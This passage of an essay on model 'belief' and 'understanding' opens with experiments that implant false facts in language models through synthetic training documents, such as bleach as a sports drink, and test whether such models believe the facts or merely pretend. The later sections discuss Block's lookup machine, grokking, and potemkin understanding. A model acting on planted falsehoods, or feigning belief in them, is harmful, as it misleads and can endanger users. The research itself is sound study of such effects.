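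The critic then tested a case in which pretending would conflict with another goal, using the claim that bleach is a good sports drink. When users made clear that they intended to drink bleach, even the model told to pretend went along only about 20 per cent of the time, and a model trained on synthetic documents went along less often. This may mean that the training had not produced a belief, but the training used fewer documents than the original experiments, and some of those documents may have contradicted the claim.

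Slocum and colleagues also compared a document-trained model with one told to pretend. The pretending model did well on direct questions but poorly when asked to examine its own reasoning. When a wrong answer would cause harm, it also abandoned technical falsehoods and false past events more often than the document-trained model did. The document-trained model was therefore probably not just pretending. Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens to look for words such as "false" and "mistaken" in the activations of a document-trained model as it used its false fact. Such words were about as rare as when a model recalls something true. But this count could miss a model that represents the fact as part of a game rather than as a mistake.

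Other results support the critic. The model that used the inverse cube law in calculations but rejected it in a text did not consistently treat it as true. Models also changed their answers readily when a simulated web search returned contrary evidence. Document-trained models often went back to the true answer, while the original model often switched to the false one if the search result supported it. People also change their minds on good evidence, but the original model had strong reason to doubt the false search results.

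The objection is a bigger problem for the word "belief" than for the idea of integration. We can ask whether a lesson about cakes changes a model's advice on bakery safety without deciding whether the model believes anything. But the training might have changed each tendency separately, and the answers would look the same as if they all depended on one representation. Intervening on the representation could help distinguish the two cases. If we changed the represented baking temperature back to 350°F and the safety advice and maintenance estimate also returned to what they had been, both would depend on that representation.

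## What each finding permits one to say about understanding

Slocum and colleagues trained models on a false fact about cakes, and much of the models' advice changed, whether or not we call that change a belief. A similar question arises about the word "understanding". When we say a model generalises, we are describing its results, and if we add that it integrates what it learned, we are claiming that a mechanism produced them. To say it understands is to claim that it also meets some standard, and we can't test that claim until somebody states the standard.

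The invented model Stepwise meets the first two descriptions, at least for one kind of question. It understands countries if that only requires getting from a person's town to the right country. The tests don't show whether it also knows that countries have governments, which a stricter definition of understanding could require.

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against naming parts of a program "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". A researcher who does this, he argued, assumes what he ought to show, and may mislead himself most of all. McDermott advised calling the program's main loop "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. The online note *wishful mnemonics* (2023) takes McDermott's criticism from Melanie Mitchell.

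Researchers call a sudden rise in a network's accuracy on examples it has not seen "grokking", a science-fiction word for deep understanding. "World model" and "workspace" also suggest more than researchers have measured. Neutral names would be better because we would then have to ask what the measurements show.

### Whether the mechanism matters

Some philosophers think that understanding depends only on behaviour, including what a system would do in situations that never arise. Michael Dummett wrote that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to speaking a language, we could credit it with the same implicit knowledge as a human speaker, however different its internal mechanisms were.

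Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argues against this view with an imaginary machine. Its programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When a user types sentence A, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the user types C, it picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types the next sentence, continuing in this way for up to an hour. The machine can reply sensibly to anything in that time, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply in advance.

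Block claims that some mechanisms rule out intelligence, whatever behaviour they produce. He does not require a system to work as people do, and accepts that Martians with very different psychological mechanisms could be intelligent.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives

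(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Storing only one reply to each remark would help, but if the user types half of the sentences, the machine still needs to cover (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ sequences of remarks. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later article, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour instead of its internal processes. But an hour's conversation would not reveal that the programmers had supplied every reply, so this counts as a fact about the machine's behaviour only if behaviour includes the history of the replies as well as the replies themselves.

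One can better defend the behavioural view by conceding the logical point and treating behaviour as evidence. No physical machine could store so many conversations, so one that replies sensibly to anything must be computing its replies. Block considers defining intelligence as the ability to give sensible replies without a combinatorial explosion, but objects that this definition already includes a condition on internal processing. He is right about the definition, but good behaviour can still be strong evidence of a suitable mechanism.

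The strength of behavioural evidence depends on which alternative to understanding is being considered. Behaviour can rule out a complete table of replies, but a patchwork of stored replies and simple tricks is harder to exclude. Block suggests combining a smaller set of stored conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which picked out words such as "father" and gave a stock response. He thinks such a hybrid might do as well as most people, since people misread sentences and get bored. His suggestion is close to the view that language models rely on many separate mechanisms. Because behaviour does not easily exclude this possibility, researchers also need to intervene on a model's activations.

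### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) state a standard for understanding in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start from Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in seeing connections, and distinguish three tiers.

| Tier | What it requires | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One internal feature that connects different appearances of the same thing | A "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet |
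| State of the world | Links between features that match the facts, in some cases updated as the facts change | Recall of facts in MLP layers, and the board representation in Othello-GPT |
| Principled | A general procedure that replaces a collection of separate facts | A small transformer that learned modular addition |

The bridge feature activated for descriptions in several languages and for pictures, and it activated most strongly only for that bridge. When researchers amplified it, the model named the bridge when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's. This shows that the feature can affect the output, but amplifying it so strongly reveals little about how the model normally uses it. The evidence that many inputs share one representation is more convincing.

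The evidence for the third tier is the most detailed. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the total reaches it, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The network soon got all its training examples right but did badly on other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. This happened only when the training also penalised large weights, which discouraged keeping memorised answers.

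The researchers found that the network treats each number as an angle and combines the angles with formulas such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

To add a and b, it in effect gives every possible answer c the score

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where the sum is over several frequencies k. The network used five, but two chosen for illustration are enough to show why it needs more than one.

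| Possible answer to 55 + 71 | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

At k = 1, 13 and 14 are barely distinguishable to the network, as are 13 and 30 at k = 20, but the total clearly favours 13. The procedure also works for sums absent from the network's training data, so it meets the standard for principled understanding.

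But this network learned only one kind of sum. In large models, Beckmann and Queloz describe "parallel mechanisms" that work on the same task. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines a rough estimate of about 92 with separate mechanisms for the final digits. They note that one mechanism may follow a general principle while others override it. In tests of logic, for instance, researchers found a circuit that tracks whether an argument is valid, but the model still tended to reject valid arguments with implausible premises.

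Beckmann and Queloz suggest that people need simple principles because their working memory is small, and that a model can understand some things without them. That may be true of the first two tiers. The third requires a principle that replaces many separate facts, so a large collection of rules that each cover a few cases would not be enough.

The tiers also don't correspond to degrees of integration. The network that adds modulo 113 has learned a principle but can't use it to work out what day of the week it will be in 55 days. Because the second tier requires true connections, a model that draws many conclusions from a false claim about baking temperature has integrated the claim without gaining this kind of understanding.

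### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions can expose the mistake.

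They represent a way of interpreting a concept as a function f that labels each possible example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f\*. A keystone, S, is a smallest set of questions that only a person with the correct interpretation would answer correctly throughout. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages, if

f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f\*

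GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then produced lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models had to define each concept, then classify examples, write their own under certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. The definitions were right 94.2 per cent of the time. The "potemkin rate" is the rate of errors on the other tasks after a correct definition, doubled for tasks where guessing would be right half the time.

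| Test | Reported rate | Actual share of errors or disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Writing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Disagreeing with its own earlier example | 0.22 | 11% |
| Marking its own answers to related questions | 0.62 | 31% |

The last two rows come from automated tests that also included two other models. In the first, a model wrote an example or a non-example and later had to identify which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time and o3-mini only 1.5 per cent, so the average is a poor estimate of any one model's rate.

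The results show that when these models defined a concept correctly, they could not be relied on to use it correctly. The results are also consistent with a model that uses one mechanism to recall definitions and another to judge examples. But a failure to write a good example could have other causes. A single prompt might require a particular theme, form and word as well as the concept. A model that receives text as tokens may lack the information about sounds that it needs for rhymes. Identifying a psychological bias in a Reddit post is also partly a matter of judgement, which three experts settled by majority.

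A single definition may also be too weak a keystone, since a student can memorise one. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore ran a simulation in which models also had to classify several examples correctly before being tested on further ones. This improved performance on the further examples only modestly.

The formal definition has a deeper problem, because it makes no allowance for slips. A person who understands haikus but miscounts the syllables in one poem has f ≠ f\*. If we include people like her, no short exam is a keystone for humans either. The researchers argue, with examples, that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' errors, but they did not measure how people perform on the same tasks. So they have not shown that the pattern is peculiar to models. The automated test has a similar weakness. They call the rate it produces a lower bound on misunderstanding,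 but a model that understands a concept may still make a mistake when marking an answer.

### The claim that models lack "strong generalisation"

One AI safety researcher has proposed that language models lack "strong generalisation", a group of abilities that lets people work in unfamiliar situations without losing track of what is happening. On this account, a person first notices that a situation is unfamiliar, then picks out the features that matter, and finally weighs the relevant concepts. The researcher accepts that models are good at the last step but argues that they are poor at the first two.

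The proposed example adapts a story about Diogenes, who is said to have answered Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped by holding up a plucked chicken. The researcher told a recent Claude model that Diogenes was holding a "small pale fellow" by the neck and arguing that the fellow was too stupid to be human. The model insisted that the fellow was human. It pointed out the resemblance to the original story and recommended using a chicken instead, but did not raise the possibility that the fellow might be a chicken.

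This could be a failure of integration, because the model recalled the story but didn't use it to question the description. But "fellow" normally means a person, and Diogenes' audience could see the chicken while the model had only the words. We can't tell whether the model lacks something people have without knowing how people respond to the same sentence.

The term covers several abilities. One of them, adaptive world modelling, is close to integration as defined here, and the experiments with words on a grid support the claim that models are weak at it. Noticing that something is unusual, connecting words to what they refer to and planning over a long period are different from integration. For example, a model could combine everything it knows and still fail to notice that a description was misleading.

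McDermott's advice applies to deficits too. "Strong generalisation" describes what people achieve, and its proponent says we don't know how they do it. If every success by a model counts as clever reuse of training data and every failure as a lack of strong generalisation, no result could count against the claim that models lack it. The claim becomes testable if we name one of the abilities involved and predict which new task a model will fail.

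### Three claims and their evidence

Beckmann and Queloz overclaim when they write that Othello-GPT shows that large language models can update "registers of facts at inference", meaning while they process an input. Othello-GPT learned only from lists of moves in a game with 64 squares. They acknowledge this limit elsewhere, and also cite preliminary evidence that the board representation depends on many local rules, such as one that applies only after a move to square A4. It would be more accurate to say that a transformer trained on Othello moves represents the board, updates that representation as the game proceeds and uses it at least some of the time. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues' study of how Llama-3-70B-Instruct tracks objects in stories provides more direct evidence about language models.

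A claim that understates a model's abilities can go as far beyond the evidence as one that overstates them. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) discusses tests in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models do well on pairs like those in training, but their accuracy falls quickly on pairs from elsewhere. Lappin takes this to suggest that they use "powerful pattern recognition techniques rather than deeper reasoning". The scores show only that models judge such pairs less accurately when the pairs differ from those in training. To attribute the fall to a lack of reasoning, a researcher would have to rule out other causes and examine the mechanism.

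Another case that Lappin describes shows why. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues tested versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car". The models almost always matched "holds" to "man" when "near the cabinet" was left out, but did worse than chance when it was included. People generally do better. In 2024, Lampinen pointed out that the people in such experiments had received instructions, while the models had received none. Given two example sentences, a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters did at least as well as people, and one with 70 billion did better on almost all the structures. Chinchilla is also a different model from the ones tested earlier, so the examples may not explain the whole improvement, but the results show that the earlier failure was not a limit on transformers in general.

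Park, Lee and colleagues claim that two components of a model's activations play some causal role in its predictions on the word-grid task. This claim can stand as written, because changing the components altered the predictions. It holds even if Arditi is right that the model only copies earlier word pairs. Their broader conclusion about why the model can do the task is much less secure.

### Whether people meet the same standard

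People don't apply their own knowledge consistently either. Lappin describes experiments in which people rated how natural sentences sounded on a four-point scale. Their ratings moved towards the middle of the scale when other text came before the sentence, even if that text was irrelevant. Pictures had little or no such effect on people, but they affected the ratings of models that can process images. Lappin suggests that people filter out the pictures, while models keep them as part of the context. Different kinds of irrelevant material therefore affected people's and models' judgements.

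The comparison can also be unfair to people. A model can look back at every word in its prompt, whereas a person who knows the grammar may still lose track of a long sentence because of limited memory. But researchers sometimes remove the least successful people before the comparison, as Wilson and Frank did, which overstates how well people do in general.

For the potemkin result, a fair comparison would give people the same 32 concepts, with the same instructions and scoring. If people who defined a concept correctly misclassified about a quarter of the examples, the models' errors would not show a kind of misunderstanding peculiar to models. If those people made almost no errors, the result would much more strongly support the view that a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person.
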